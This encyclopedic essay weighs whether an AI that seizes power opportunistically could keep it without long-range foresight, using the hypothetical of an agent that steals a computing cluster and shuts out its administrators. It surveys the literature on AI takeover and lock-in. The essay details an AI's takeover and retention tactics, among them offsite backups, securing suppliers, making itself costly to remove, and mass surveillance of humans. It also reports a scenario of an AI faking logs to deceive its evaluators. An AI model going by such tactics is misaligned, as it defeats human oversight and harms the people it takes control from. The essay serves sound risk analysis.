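# Whether seized power can be retained without sustained strategic foresight

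## What it means to seize power, hold it and look ahead

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems seize power from humans. Writers on AI risk have mostly pictured such a system as a planner that has a goal, identifies power as a means to it, and acts when it is likely to succeed. Some scenarios require less planning. In an opportunistic takeover, a system seizes control because a chance appears, not as part of a long-range plan. Critics of these scenarios tend to accept that such a system could seize power but doubt that it could keep it. They argue that people will try to take power back, and that a system that cannot think far ahead will eventually fail to stop them.

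Suppose a company runs an AI agent on a cluster of ten thousand chips. The agent comes across an administrator's password in a log file, though it wasn't looking for one. The password gives access to the cluster's controls and to the $30 million account that pays for electricity and repairs. The agent's job is running late and more chips would speed it up, so it uses the password to shut the human administrators out and gives every chip to its own work, with no plan for the following month.

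To still have the cluster and the money in a year, the agent would have to withstand the owners' response and keep the cluster running. Within hours, the administrators notice that they cannot log in. They can call the bank, which can freeze the account, or walk into the building and cut the power. If the agent somehow gets through the first week, it faces slower problems: the electricity bill is due every month, chips burn out and somebody has to replace them, a software update closes the hole the agent came in by, and the owners hire a security firm with its own AI systems. The agent could deal with some of these problems as they arise, but it would have to move the money before the bank froze the account, because afterward the money would be out of reach.

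### Power, and what it takes to keep it

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the usual definition of power in this debate, which is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) keeps this definition and lists money and computing technology as examples, so the agent on the cluster has clearly gained power in this sense.

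As Bales points out, the definition describes power *to* do things, which differs from power *over* people, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Someone can gain power to do things without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may get rich while patients get well. Stealing chips does reduce the owners' power, because a chip running the agent's job isn't running theirs. Power over people matters once the agent wants to keep the chips. Bales argues that an AI might want such power to use human labour, or to stop humans from shutting it down or building a rival. To keep ten thousand chips running, the agent needs a bank, a power company and a repair crew to carry on as usual, so defending even a modest holding can require influence well beyond it.

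Seizing power means gaining control of resources or decisions against the will of those who held them. Holding power means keeping that control while others try to take it back. An agent has not seized a computing cluster that its owners gave it. If it stole the cluster and the owners have not yet noticed, it has not yet had to hold it, so keeping the cluster for the first week is poor evidence that it could still keep it in the second month.

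Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system seeking power in ways they did not intend and stop it. Correction can be easy, as when a lab sees that its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It could be very hard if the system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith warns that the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it is non-trivial, especially on a large scale. He treats getting and keeping power together there, but the argument over opportunistic takeover starts from the distinction between them.

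A seizure may not leave a system with more power than it had. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that power, understood as something useful for most goals, does not rank all of an agent's options. For some pairs of options, nobody can say which offers more power without knowing what the agent wants. An agent that steals a computing cluster goes from having a small share of the chips and its owners' trust to having all the chips and no trust. It has gained if it needs one huge calculation finished by Friday, but probably not if it needs a little computing every day for ten years, unless it can keep the cluster. Tarsney expects the usefulness of power to predict behaviour better where an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and an agent that has stolen a single cluster is far from that.

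### Why holding matters to the risk argument

Carlsmith's fourth premise is that some AI systems will seek power in unintended ways with very large effects, say more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking will scale until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The sixth is that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, loosely one that drastically reduces the value of the futures still open to civilisation. A seizure that humans reverse within a week could help make the fourth premise true without making the fifth true. If the AI seized a national power grid instead of the cluster, thousands of people might die that week, but humans would still be running the country afterwards. Carlsmith put the chance of all six premises coming true by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. Doubts about whether an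 AI could hold power affect that estimate through the fifth premise.

He also gives a reason to take permanence seriously here, though it would seem far-fetched for an ordinary accident. A system trying to keep its power would work against the people trying to remove it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist. The dispute is over how well the system could resist if it could not see far ahead.

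Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, include permanence in their grading of loss-of-control events. They rate each scenario by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can be contained, though this may take great effort or sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the example. The cluster theft, undone in a week, looks like a deviation, and the week without a power grid looks bounded. Better defence by the system would make either one more persistent without making the original seizure any larger.

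Published definitions differ on whether an episode that humans can reverse counts as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control", a condition that depends on what people can see at the time and could change within days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording and bases its incident response scheme on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible. According to Stix and colleagues, the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. So even if critics are right that an AI without foresight would lose the power it seized, the episode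 could still count as a loss of control if regaining control were extremely costly.

Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that this would happen if AI caused enough disruption. An agent that lost the cluster within days might still do lasting damage, so showing that it could not hold power would not show that it was safe.

### Two horizons

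"Looking ahead" covers two things. A system's planning horizon is how far ahead it can work out the consequences of its actions well enough to choose between them. Its goal horizon is how far into the future the outcomes it cares about extend. The two are easy to conflate, and Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* does so when it contrasts systems that have only short-term goals with systems that plan their own long-term strategies.

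In a later essay on when to worry about power-seeking, Carlsmith lists an adequate time horizon (elsewhere "adequate temporal horizon") among the conditions for an AI to go rogue in the way the standard argument predicts. The system has to care about outcomes far enough off that it has time to gain power and then use it. For example, if a system has five minutes to fetch a coffee and cannot take over the world in that time, trying to take over doesn't help it fetch the coffee. Similarly, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computing power but not have time to do so. No fixed length counts as adequate, because a system that can take and use power faster can do so within a shorter horizon.

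The agent on the cluster meets this condition if its job runs until Friday. It then has a reason to take the chips on Monday night and defend them for four days, but after Friday it may have no reason to defend them. Carlsmith writes in a footnote to the 2021 report that agents with short-term objectives are more likely to give up a form of power once they are done with it, while agents with long-term objectives are more likely to want to keep it. If an agent no longer has the cluster in a year, it may have given it up by choice, so losing it would not show whether the agent could have kept it.

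Bales makes a related distinction between broadly and narrowly scoped goals. A stock-trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means, has a use for power at every future date. A system that aims only to advise on a single trade within the next minute has almost no use for it. Bales treats whether AI systems will develop broad goals as an open empirical question. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems that optimise over unbounded stretches of time. He does expect people to want help with managing a retirement portfolio or growing a company over five years, and five years would be ample for the cluster.

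Decision theory gives the distinction a sharper form. Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow through a tree *t* yields a lottery, which is a probability distribution over those outcomes. If $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is the set of lotteries open to the agent, the value of reaching *t* is the expected utility of the best one:

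$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(t)} u(l)$$

At every choice, the idealised agent takes the branch with the highest value. To calculate that value, it must see each branch to its end, so its planning horizon covers the whole tree. This assumption suits a question about what agents have reason to want, but it leaves open what a short-sighted agent could keep. An agent with a short planning horizon sees the tree only to some depth and has to guess the rest. An agent with a short goal horizon may see the whole tree, but it gives equal utility to outcomes that differ only after a certain date.

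A system may be able to plan further ahead than its goals extend, or not as far. It might be able to plan a year of lawsuits and cyberattacks in detail but care about nothing after tonight. Another system might need the cluster for ten years to achieve its goal but be unable to foresee anything past tomorrow. This second system would want to keep the chips and would fight off any attack it saw, but it would not foresee that the account it used to pay this month's bill would lead investigators to its backups. Critics of opportunistic takeover have this second system in mind.

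Behaviour with delayed benefits is weak evidence that an agent plans far ahead. Carlsmith cites squirrels, which bury nuts for the winter, to caution against assuming that a task requires planning because humans would plan it. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, carries out flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he is unsure whether it represents their distant consequences.

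Carlsmith's report also uses the term "strategic awareness", which bears on foresight. A system has it if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and maintaining power over humans and the world around it. As a loose test, such a system could predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as a human could. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans ahead but fails the test because its model of the world covers only the board. Because the definition includes maintaining power, a system that fully met it would already understand a good deal about keeping a stolen cluster, and Carlsmith stipulates that the systems at the centre of his argument do meet it. But he also says that strategic awareness comes in degrees. A system can know in March that a shutdown would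 end its control without being able to foresee how the shutdown will happen in June. An opportunistic takeover needs enough awareness to recognise a chance, but it may not need enough to foresee what follows.

### Three grades of defence

Suppose the agent does want to still have the cluster in a year. Reactive defence means answering each threat once it is visible, without predicting later ones, as when the agent restores its access every time an administrator revokes it. A standing routine is a defensive rule that someone plans once and that then runs without further planning, such as a nightly backup to machines in another country. Sustained foresight means continuing to anticipate opponents' new moves for as long as one holds power. The dispute is over which of these an agent needs to hold power.

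Critics of the idea of opportunistic takeover say that a system needs sustained foresight to keep the power it seizes. They argue that people who have lost power change their methods and find allies until something works, and that a system that cannot anticipate them will soon lose what it took. Defenders reply that less foresight can be enough, because some gains bring lock-in, a state that is very likely to last a very long time once reached, and many copies of the system can guard the other gains.

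## The case that holding power takes sustained foresight

The critics' argument rests on a difference between the night of the theft and all the nights after it. The agent on the cluster needed one password and a few minutes when nobody was watching. Its owners can take as long as they like to get the chips back. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Seizing power takes one opening. The agent doesn't have to predict the opening, only to recognise it, and the owners are unprepared because they don't know that an attack is coming.
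2. Surprise works once. As soon as the administrators find that they cannot log in, they know they have an opponent and begin to study it.
3. The owners can try one method after another, learn from each failure and choose when to try again. They need to succeed once, whereas the agent has to stop every attempt.
4. Some methods leave the agent no chance to respond after they take effect, so it has to prepare for them beforehand.
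5. Preparing for an attack means predicting it. Because the owners keep inventing new attacks, the agent has to go on predicting for as long as it holds the cluster.
6. An agent that cannot do this will sooner or later meet an attack it did not prepare for, and lose.

The steps combine points from several writers, none of whom sets out the whole argument.

Much depends on the owners' freedom to keep trying. Suppose they make one attempt a week and each has a 5% chance of working. That 5% is the agent's loss rate, the chance in each period that it loses what it holds. If the rate stays at $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that the agent still has the cluster after $n$ weeks is

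$$(1-p)^n$$

which comes to 36% after twenty weeks and 7% after a year. If the owners learn from their failures, $p$ rises and the agent does worse. But if something keeps $p$ down to 0.1%, the agent has a 95% chance of lasting the year. The critics' claim is that only foresight could keep it that low.

### What the owners could do

The simplest countermeasure is to shut the agent down by cutting power to the building that houses its chips. An agent with no running chips cannot respond, so anything that saves it must already be in place, such as a copy on machines elsewhere. A nightly backup would be enough, and the agent wouldn't need to predict which night the power would be cut. But it would need to have thought of making backups, and an agent that seized the chips because its job was late may not have thought of that by the next day.

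Cutting off an agent's supplies works more slowly. Suppose the power company gives thirty days' notice before it disconnects the building, and finding another supplier takes ten days. The agent can wait for the notice before it starts looking. But if spare chips take six months to arrive and the manufacturer stops deliveries without notice, an agent that looks for a new seller only when its chips begin to fail will spend half a year losing chips it cannot replace.

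The owners could also build a coalition. On its own, the power company might be happy to keep a customer with $30 million to spend, and so might the chip maker. But once the owners have persuaded both of them, the bank and every rival supplier to refuse the agent's business, the agent has nobody left to buy from. Its best chance was earlier, when it could have paid for a year's electricity in advance or offered a rival company a share of the chips. To do either in time, it would have had to foresee that a supplier that was still friendly might turn against it.

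Delayed retaliation is the hardest threat to defend against. Suppose the owners appear to give up. For three months the agent's payments go through and nobody touches the building. Meanwhile, a security firm traces those payments, finds the machines that hold the agent's backups and obtains court orders in each country. Then, in a single night, all the machines lose power and all the accounts freeze. An agent that only reacts to threats can't stop this, because it sees no threat for three months and then has no time to respond. Its nightly backups don't help, since the owners have been watching where they go.

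### Fortune, war and strategic skill

In chapter 7 of *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli observes that private citizens who become princes through good fortune rise easily but struggle to keep their position. They depend on the goodwill and luck of whoever raised them, and they have no loyal forces of their own. His main example is Cesare Borgia, who owed his state to his father, Pope Alexander VI. Borgia told Machiavelli that he had prepared for everything that might happen when his father died, but had not expected to be close to death himself at the time.

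Machiavelli clearly supports the claim that power is harder to hold than to seize, but he offers less support for the claim that holding it takes foresight. The weakness he describes is a lack of foundations, which he thinks a very able prince can lay after taking power, at some risk to his rule. Cesare Borgia planned further ahead than most rulers and still lost everything, partly because he was ill when his father, Pope Alexander VI, died.

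In a comment under Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that tried to take over the world by force would give everyone else a strong motive to fight back, including other AIs whose goals the takeover would frustrate. He doubts that AIs would unite against humans, and expects any such war to be fought between coalitions that each include both humans and AIs. The cluster's owners might likewise find allies among AI systems at the bank or the power company that respond as fast as the agent does.

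Barnett's conclusion, however, is about whether an AI would start the fight. He argues that war is wasteful and the loser may face shutdown, so an AI that wants paperclips might do better to sell its labour and buy them. He adds that he isn't claiming AIs would be weaker than humans or bad at coordinating. His argument doesn't mention foresight, but the losses from a war can only deter an agent that sees the war coming. An agent that grabs a cluster because its job is late hasn't thought about a war, so the losses Barnett describes wouldn't deter it, though it would still suffer them.

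Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* considers an AI whose only aim is to have made a single paperclip, and which might take over the world to check and recheck that it has. If the attempt carried even a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, takeover would be less appealing. But the AI has to estimate that chance before it can be cautious about it. Poor foresight may therefore make an AI more likely to try to seize power and less likely to keep it.

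Erich Grunewald replied to Barnett that Neanderthals went extinct, largely because of human activity, even though they too had a strong motive to fight back, violence also harmed *Homo sapiens* and no single human was in charge. Barnett accepted that one population sometimes displaces another but denied that this happens by default. The example also weakens the critics' case, because presumably no band of humans planned the displacement over the millennia it took.

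Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come closest to the critics' demand for foresight. They define strategic competence as the ability to anticipate other agents' responses, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when initial actions fail, and they distinguish it from skill at technical problems. They argue that anyone who proposes a scenario in which an AI successfully adapts to human opposition must explain why the AI would have these abilities. For example, an agent that finds a password in a log file and uses it has not shown that it can predict what its owners will tell the bank.

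This puts the burden of proof on those who predict lasting takeovers, which seems fair, but it doesn't show that an AI would lack strategic competence. Sienicki and Sienicki define strategic competence more broadly than foresight, so an agent that revises its plans after each attack but never predicts one has part of it. They also note that an AI can cause serious failures without any strategic competence.

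### Humans with short-term AI as the opponent

Barak and Edelman classify goals by how soon anyone can judge the work. Designing a bridge or writing a piece of software is a short-term goal because people can evaluate the result on its own merits. The head of a company or a country pursues long-term goals, using strategies that nobody can assess confidently until they have been carried out. Choosing stocks to maximise next week's return is short-term, while maximising a company's market value over a decade is long-term. They class taking over the world as long-term because they suppose it would require planning over long periods and around many other agents. An AI might have to found companies to raise money, win political campaigns in several countries and build secret laboratories.

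They argue that AI can take control from humans only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone could build an AI that plans successfully over years. The second is that in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so a country or company using only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. They think the second hypothesis is necessary because a hostile AI would have to overpower the humans of its time, who will have short-term AI to help them.

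They therefore think the contest that matters is between a long-term AI and humans with good short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The owners of the cluster would resemble the first firm. Their AI systems would search the logs, trace the money and look for remaining holes in the software, and people would decide what to do with the results.

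Barak and Edelman expect the human-led firm to keep up because skill at processing information brings diminishing returns at longer horizons. The further ahead anyone predicts, the more uncertainty remains that skill cannot remove. Weather models that need enormous computing power beat simple methods for forecasts of days to weeks, but not beyond that. Barak and Edelman think business and politics work similarly, with errors growing over longer horizons until the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb.

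They also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence, because if boards also select for charisma, the average score of chief executives will fall even if intelligence helps at every level. Edelman concedes in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts on the forum LessWrong, that this might be the weakest point in the essay.

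Barak and Edelman also suggest that engineers might extract powerful short-term modules from a long-term system, although Edelman later agreed that this was more likely than not to be extremely hard. They expect limits on data and computing power to restrain an AI that tries to improve itself by rewriting its code. They also doubt that training on short tasks would reliably produce long-term goals. A language model that optimised its total score for predicting a long passage could write "blah" over and over, because a few bad predictions at the start would make every later word easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this, which they took to illustrate that systems optimise the short-term objective of their training.

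Their remarks on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, are out of date. In November 2022 they wrote that it had seen very limited success outside games and other simple settings. They reasoned that if every action risks a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. With a 1% risk per action, a system would get through a hundred actions 37% of the time and through a thousand about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training AI agents for long tasks, so this obstacle no longer supports a forecast that AI will stay short-sighted.

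The essay gives the critics reason to think the owners would be more formidable. But it doesn't show that a holder without foresight would lose, because Barak and Edelman assume that a takeover needs long-term planning.

### Replies to Barak and Edelman

Sam Marks questioned that assumption on LessWrong. He described a system that writes business plans and whose only goal is to lower a number in its computer's memory before the current session ends. It would have no reason to plan ahead to disempower anyone. But if it had accumulated enough resources by normal means, it might one day have the opportunity for a takeover, in which it would take control of its computers and set the number directly.

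Edelman asked why a system without superhuman long-term planning would be more likely to take over in this way than ambitious humans with short-term AI. He thought coordination and mutually assured destruction could stop such an AI, as they stop humans, if it was not significantly more capable than its human-run adversaries. Marks answered that competent humans with short-term AI could plausibly take over too, but that he would call this misuse. They did not discuss how long the system could keep its computers, though a few minutes would be enough for the goal Marks gave it.

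Another commenter argued that if AI had no advantage in long-term planning, a superintelligent system would choose short plans that suited its strengths, such as breaking into as many computers as it could. This seems right about seizing power, but it doesn't answer the critics' question of whether the system could hold that power over the following months.

A longer reply in the same discussion describes how training could unintentionally lengthen an AI's horizon. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code and scores it by results, including what users report in the first hour. Some code will score well because it hides problems by altering logs or faking the reports. Weeks later, the company talks to users directly, discovers the tampering and trains the AI against it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the company would catch later, in which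 case it now cares about something weeks away. Each round of correction removes only the tampering that people discover. The commenter put the chance of a significant problem like this at perhaps 40%, as a wild guess.

Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore the concern the commenter was raising. He expected people to notice some effects of the tampering and become alarmed, unless the AI hid it almost infallibly. He also thought much of the cost would fall on the company itself, as it does when a firm hires a dishonest employee, so the company would have a reason to act. The commenter agreed that tampering would probably hurt profits at first, but feared that this would encourage quick fixes. A company can train away any failure common enough to cost it money, the commenter argued, and competitors will press it to do so without solving the underlying problem.

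The tampering argument is mainly about goals, but it also bears on planning ability, which the critics' case depends on. To avoid being discovered three weeks from now, an AI has to work out what the company will check then. An AI that had done this would have had practice at anticipating how people look for its misbehaviour, and it would need that skill during the owners' three quiet months. Anticipating a coalition with court orders would still be much harder than anticipating a company's audits.

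The same commenter doubted that humans could rely on their short-term AI. If AI becomes superhuman at short tasks, people will need AI systems to contain other AI systems. If many of those systems have alignment problems, the defenders may join the attackers. The security firm's AI, for example, would also have access to the cluster's passwords. Barak and Edelman put more hope in prevention, such as software mathematically proven to be secure, and the commenter agreed that in cybersecurity the defender might win even against a much more capable attacker.

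### If nobody can see far ahead

If the distant future is too chaotic for an AI to plan for, as critics who borrow the claim about diminishing returns argue, it is also too chaotic for the cluster's owners. Neither side could see five years ahead, and the cluster might go to whichever had more money and machines and reacted faster. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI's advantage to lie in short-term work, so this kind of contest could suit the agent. In the discussion, Barak mentioned that an earlier draft had cited cockroaches and crocodiles, which have survived for a very long time with simple strategies, but Edelman didn't like the example.

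One commenter thought the essay misapplied chaos theory. Small errors eventually swamp any prediction about a system that stays within fixed bounds, but wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, so long-term planning could still help. Barak replied that fairly simple rules best capture the predictable part of the future and that the rest is noise. If he is right, a holder of power could get much of the benefit of long-range planning from a standing routine such as "keep spare money and keep adding machines". It takes little skill to foresee that the agent will want money for lawyers, even though nobody can foresee which judge will hear the owners' case in two years.

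Unpredictability still tends to favour the challengers, since they need only one success and every accident gives them another chance. This makes power hard to hold even for the far-sighted. Suppose the agent's 5% weekly loss rate consists of roughly 3% from attacks that a good planner would foresee and 2% from accidents that nobody could. Perfect foresight would raise its chance of lasting a year from 7% to 35%. To do much better, it would need reserves, such as spare machines, that let it survive an accident. These would also protect it from some attacks it had not foreseen, so the critics go too far when they say that preparing for an attack always means predicting it.

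The critics can fairly answer that none of the owners' countermeasures takes five years. A parts shortage develops over six months and the secret preparations for April take three, and careful thought probably still helps at that range. Their argument still supports the claim that a holder has to anticipate what its opponents can prepare in secret over weeks or months, and has to keep doing so for as long as they keep trying. It no longer supports the stronger claim that an AI must be able to plan years or decades ahead to hold power for that long. An agent that could look three months ahead, and did so again every week, might hold the cluster for years without ever planning that far ahead.

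## The reply that some gains cannot be undone

The critics' case depends on the owners being able to try again. Defenders of the idea of opportunistic takeover reply that an agent needs foresight only while somebody can still fight back, and that some seizures take away that ability. After such a seizure, the agent's loss rate would drop close to zero and stay there, whether or not it could plan.

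### When there is no way back

A seizure of power could become irreversible because its opponents are gone, are too weak to undo it, or would suffer more from undoing it than from living with it.

The cluster's owners might disappear if the theft bankrupted the company, its staff found other jobs and no creditor thought the ten thousand ageing chips were worth suing over. For humanity as a whole, the equivalent is extinction. But an AI that removed its opponents by killing everyone would also kill the people who kept it running. If it did so before it could operate the power stations itself, humanity's loss would be permanent, but the AI would soon lose the power it had seized. To avoid that, it would have to plan its supplies in advance, even with no opponents left.

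Opponents who survive may be too weak to matter. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, mentions an AI that takes power from humanity but conserves the species, as people have done with giant pandas. Keeping power over opponents that weak would not require foresight. But weak opponents can recover. The cluster's owners might be broke this year and find an investor next year, so the agent would have to keep them poor or pull further ahead of them. Holden Karnofsky suggests in *Weak point in “most important century”* that a gap could widen quickly if AI automates science, because whoever gets there a few months early could gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries.

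Sometimes opponents could undo a seizure but would rather not. Suppose the agent uses spare chips to run the appointment systems of forty hospitals, and the hospitals scrap their old ones. The owners can still cut the power, but doing so would throw forty hospitals into chaos to recover some chips. Karnofsky describes a similar situation between states, where attacks remain possible but are so risky and damaging that the major powers leave each other alone. This protection can wear away without any attack. If the hospitals spend six months installing a replacement system, the owners can then cut the power with little disruption. An agent that didn't foresee this is back in the position the critics describe.

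### Lock-in, and why past regimes lacked it

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022, republished by Forethought in 2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed argument that a holder of power could make it last. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, but they say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

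In their definition, a feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. These are the probabilities an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, so a ruler's own confidence in his regime doesn't count.

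This definition covers more than rulers who stay in power. Finnveden and colleagues count human extinction as a lock-in, and also a case where independent groups of settlers leave for space in so many directions that nobody could ever coordinate them again. Neither case requires anyone to hold power. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) calls the definition the best available but notes that it sets no sharp threshold, since "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree. One advantage of the definition is that it includes rulers who could change course but never will, whom a definition requiring change to be impossible would leave out.

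Many rulers have wanted to keep things as they were forever, and they have all failed. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four reasons and argue that AGI could weaken each of them:

- Outsiders intervened. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire stood for about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. A world government would have no foreign states to fear.
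- Rulers aged and died, and their successors had other ideas. AI systems need not do either.
- New technologies favoured new values. Agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. A coalition that was already far ahead could ride out such changes.
- Insiders rebelled, often because soldiers or police joined a coup or stood aside. A regime that automated its army with loyal AI systems would not depend on them.

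The gain from abolishing old age is uncertain. The economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. The answer about outsiders is weaker still, because it assumes there are none. Karnofsky reviews a similar list and singles out competition between societies as the source of instability that technology seems least likely to remove. Governments with very advanced AI could still attack one another. The critics' argument depends on such opponents, who are outside the holder's control and free to prepare.

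### Keeping a goal fixed

An institution that means to pursue one goal for a million years needs a record of the goal that doesn't decay. Written rules leave gaps, since nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a dilemma they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing the goal in a mind, such as an AI that has spent a long time learning from the founders how they would want it to apply in awkward cases. Because that mind is digital, error correction can preserve it exactly. Suppose each bit of the record has a 1% chance of flipping in a year. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong after a year is

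$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03%, and with five copies it is about 0.001%. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of copies, and cleverer codes achieve the same with much less storage. A similar method works for computation: several machines perform each step, and the most common answer goes on to the next one.

The calculation only works if the copies fail independently. Random hardware faults mostly affect copies independently, but an earthquake that flattens a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also spread copies around the world. This would give less protection against an opponent who had located all of them, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that deliberate action could still wipe out a goal stored this way.

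Even a perfectly stored goal can change as systems use it. An AI has to learn new facts and habits to act competently, and if its values are tangled up with everything else it knows, as people's seem to be, learning could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. For a hard decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AI, tells it only what it needs to know and asks for a judgment. To check that the wording of the briefing didn't decide the answer, it gives other copies the same evidence in a different order and has them compare conclusions. It regularly resets ordinary working systems to a version it has already tested. Systems that need long experience work under supervisors that have learned less, and so had less chance to drift, and that can veto anything that looks catastrophic. If some argument reliably corrupts every AI that hears it, the institution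 can keep its systems from hearing it. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress altogether.

Most of these are standing routines, so running them doesn't require predicting what will happen. But a system that forgets what it learned may lose its knowledge of its opponents. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that constant resets are incompatible with acting competently in the world, which is why they add the supervisors. If the agent on the cluster reset itself every night, it would still want the chips a year later, but unless it kept good notes, it would not remember its earlier dealings with the owners' lawyers.

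They are less sure of this part of the argument than of the part about storage. They think it is more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all drift from within, but they can't show that they have ruled out every source of it.

Natural disasters are an easier problem because they can't learn where backups are kept and target them. With spare copies and supplies in many places, only a global disaster could end the institution, and Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly because dust would block the sun and kill crops. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared, and diseases wouldn't affect it.

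### The dominant institution

The agent's opponents do learn, and Finnveden and colleagues consider them only after making three assumptions: the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, it can produce any number of AI agents that stay aligned with its goal, and those agents will try to survive and keep coercive power for as long as possible. They call this a "dominant institution" and argue that nobody on Earth could overthrow it.

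Such an institution could do for itself everything that the agent on the cluster relies on others to do. Its own systems would generate the electricity, build the chips and command the army. A boycott by banks and suppliers would not hurt it. Outsiders could harm it only by actively working against it, and it could watch what they did.

At the extreme, it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate the cost from 2022 prices. Renting eight leading AI chips then cost about $10 an hour, and together those chips probably had at least the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. They expect the cost to fall greatly relative to world output, because the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6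 to 300 per decade and because AGI could make the world much richer. Even without economic growth, a hundredfold fall in price would reduce the cost to about 7% of world output.

They think far less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would need to stop people from acquiring hugely destructive weapons, building a rival military power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It might also have to suppress AI systems more capable than its own, since it may not understand what a more capable system is doing.

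Surveillance is the strongest part of the defenders' case because it replaces some of the foresight that the critics demand. If a loyal AI had monitored every investigator during the three quiet months on the cluster, the agent would have learned of the plan in the first week and could have reacted to it. A serious attempt to overthrow a dominant institution would probably take many steps, several of them obviously dangerous, and the institution could learn from any it nearly missed. The watcher would still have to recognise where the steps were leading, but that is much easier halfway through a plan than before anyone has thought of it.

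Cybersecurity is the main uncertainty that Finnveden and colleagues admit. A hack that would do only limited damage in a decentralised world might cause worldwide damage if power were very centralised. This is a serious gap, because the institution relies on enormous numbers of similar machines, which may all share the same software flaw. An attack through such a flaw could also be over before a watcher could react.

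They make an exception for aliens, who might be stronger than the institution when it met them. Robin Hanson (2022) similarly argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power that dominated Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This counts against claims that control would be permanent, but it doesn't help people who want to regain control of Earth this century.

### Bostrom's threshold

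The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in his book *Superintelligence* with much weaker assumptions about technology. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, summarises his "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A singleton is a power that is internally coordinated and has no opponents. It is wise if it is patient and understands existential risks well enough to be careful about them. A set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could go on to take over much of the accessible universe.

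Bostrom thought this threshold was low enough that humanity's present abilities already exceed it. A wise singleton with today's technology could put off dangerous inventions, improve its institutions first and expand into space when it was ready. Natural disasters are rare enough that it would not need to hurry. An AI with only a few narrow strengths might also exceed the threshold.

Bostrom's threshold does not show that a fairly limited AI could keep what it seized, because the threshold concerns only capability and his definition of a wise singleton already assumes patience. A system that exceeds the threshold but grabs whatever will speed up today's job is not a wise singleton, so his claim does not cover how long it would last. The definition also assumes there are no opponents, who are the only threats the critics' argument is about.

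### Getting to dominance

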